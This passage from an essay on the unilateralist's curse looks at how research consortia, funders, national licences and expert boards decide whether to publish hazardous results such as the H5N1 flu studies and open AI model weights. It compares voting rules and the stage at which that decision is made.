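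Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions already prevent most of the damage. A chemist can safely send a promising malaria drug on for further testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to find them. Armstrong names three exceptions: small chances of disaster, weakly regulated areas and new technologies. He expected future AI to fall under all three. Europe's AI Act has since added regulation, but its strictest duties apply only to the largest models, and no later trial catches a mistake once the weights are public.

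The hardest assumption to satisfy is that everybody will obey the vote, because anyone who already has the file can ignore a majority decision. If one of the five partners votes but publishes whenever its own estimate is positive, the probability that the harmful result gets out rises from 3% to 17%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group might reasonably exclude such a member from the vote. That is fair, but the excluded member would still have the file and could publish it.

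In April 2012 Fouchier told reporters, "We simply will never apply for an export permit" for a scientific manuscript (CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*), but he applied within weeks under threat of prison. Consortium partners who want to stop an outvoted colleague from publishing have only a contract to enforce, mostly after the results are out.

### What the real rules do

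Free publication is the practical default for model weights, because any partner with a copy can post them. The easiest improvement is to reduce the number of copies. If only one partner holds the finished weights, the probability of a wrongful release falls from 58% to 16%, even without an agreed voting rule. The same reasoning applies to papers. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist can permanently release a technological hazard, and it deliberately omits citations that would lead readers to hazards already in print.

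The partners' right to object under Horizon Europe's contracts is much weaker than a veto. An objector has to show harm to its own interests, and under DESCA it can delay a paper for at most 90 days. If the grant promises open weights, the partners also have to vote to withhold them rather than to release them. Withholding them takes four votes when all five partners attend. If the release would be harmful by one standard deviation, the vote to stop it fails 18% of the time, whereas a rule requiring four votes for release would let it through only 0.3% of the time.

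Under DESCA, the same change needs only three votes to pass in a written vote, so it would wrongly fail 3% of the time. The university should therefore ask for a written vote, although the company might still veto the result and the funder has to agree.

Bostrom and colleagues note that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws creates a new unilateralist situation between nations, because the government that views a release most favourably is the likeliest to allow it. National licences still help, because a partner has to want to publish and its government has to permit it. If the partner and the government in each of five countries err independently 16% of the time, the probability that a harmful result is released in at least one country is 12%, compared with 58% without licences. But governments do not always judge independently, as when the Dutch decision in 2012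 relied heavily on the American board's advice. No EU country normally requires a licence for weights, so for now the probability for weights remains 58% under the same assumptions.

Under EU rules, one member state can sometimes block another's licence. This reduces the risk that one lenient government will allow a dangerous result to be published, but adds the risk that one overly cautious government will block a publication unnecessarily.

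A funder's contract can bind laboratories in more countries than a national law can. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that foreign laboratories had to follow American rules under the American grant that paid for the flu work. A single grant agreement can likewise bind partners in five countries. In a joint call, each agency pays its own team, so no agency's contract covers all the teams.

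Expert boards add people who have no stake in the result, but their members usually read the same papers and hear the same briefings. The NSABB's reversal in 2012 is consistent with this, since most of its members changed their positions together when their evidence changed. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, which nobody has measured, the board's 23 members would have provided about as much information as two independent judges. A consortium that sets up a board would gain more from commissioning a second, separate test of the model than from adding ten members.

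A gatekeeper such as IBBIS decides who gets access to a result, which avoids the choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. But the curse still applies, because each new recipient could leak the material. Suppose each approved applicant has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and 63% with 100. With the 1,000 experts Fouchier had in mind, a leak would be practically certain. Managed access therefore suits material that only a few dozen people need. Sorting material by hazard, as IBBIS does, keeps the most dangerous part within a small group.

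### Deciding at the proposal

Before the work begins, there are no results to leak, and one funder can decide for everyone. The flu dispute is the best argument for deciding at this stage, because Fouchier had described his result at a conference before any board saw the paper. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends judging the danger before the work starts where possible. It adds that late attempts at secrecy can backfire, because attackers can learn from a public row which methods experts fear most.

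The US health department's 2013 framework for flu research put two vetoes at this stage. According to Epstein, the department's refusal stopped the funding, but the agency could still refuse if the department approved. That made wrongful approval less likely. But a veto only affects proposals that reach it, and very few reached the review that replaced this one in 2017.

Early decisions rely on less information. If judging a model before anyone has trained it doubles the typical error, a single funder approves a release that is harmful by the same amount 31% of the time. That is less often than when five partners with good evidence can each publish, but ten times as often as under a majority vote with good evidence.

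In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations added an immune gene to mousepox, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Lewis and colleagues report that another group at the same institution thought the researchers could have predicted the result. If experts disagree about a known result, they are unlikely to agree about a future one.

Asking researchers to check themselves at the start does not solve this. The Netherlands adopted a biosecurity code of conduct for scientists in 2007, and Fouchier sat on its advisory board. According to Koos van der Bruggen in the Arms Control Law interview, Fouchier used the code when he started the H5N1 project and concluded that the work was compatible with it. Van der Bruggen explains that a code makes people think about the issues but does not tell them whether a particular experiment is acceptable.

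Another danger of deciding early is losing the option to decide differently later. In the EUROPA contest, the Commission required open weights from the start, so it could not later choose whether to release them. A grant can avoid this by setting the decision procedure at the proposal stage and leaving the decision itself until later.

### Deciding during the work

Midway through a project, the partners have some evidence, and few people hold the result. NIH's stop-and-report rule for coronavirus research in Wuhan applies at this stage, as does the Dutch academy's proposal to repeat the assessment during a project. OpenAI's staged release also fits here, because at each step OpenAI could still withhold the larger model. Circumstances can change the answer. Van der Bruggen said the same experiment would be no problem in a secure Rotterdam laboratory but extremely problematic in Damascus, then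 a war zone.

A threshold that the partners agree on in advance also weakens the influence of private interests. Before training, the company in the five-country group does not know whether its own product will depend on the model that fails the test, as it does in month 34. The threshold may still be wrong, but the company can't adjust it to suit one release.

The drawback of a threshold is that somebody has to pay for testing and act on the results. A threshold is worth little if no partner is responsible for checking it, and *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that scientific incentives discourage researchers from seeking early advice. A funder could overcome this by making a payment depend on the test report.

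### Deciding at publication

Reviewers have the best evidence at the last stage. The NSABB changed its advice partly because the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, which no reviewer of the original proposal could have known. Anthropic's lattice papers also support a check at this point, because outside cryptographers established within two weeks that the attack did not break the standards.

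Late review has rarely stopped publication, though. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 US directive left only two options for fundamental research, open publication or classification. Classifying the flu papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Editors have almost always published papers on more dangerous viruses in full, usually with extra detail on safety and often with an editorial on the scientific benefits.

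Holding back a detail at this stage can also hurt defenders. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited how many laboratories could work on an antitoxin. The secrecy delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than first reported. When other groups obtained the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings about how new the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked against it.

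These researchers could at least remove the sequence from their paper. If a consortium first considers the danger when its model's weights are due for release, it has no such passage to remove and little time to arrange a delay or find a host for the model.
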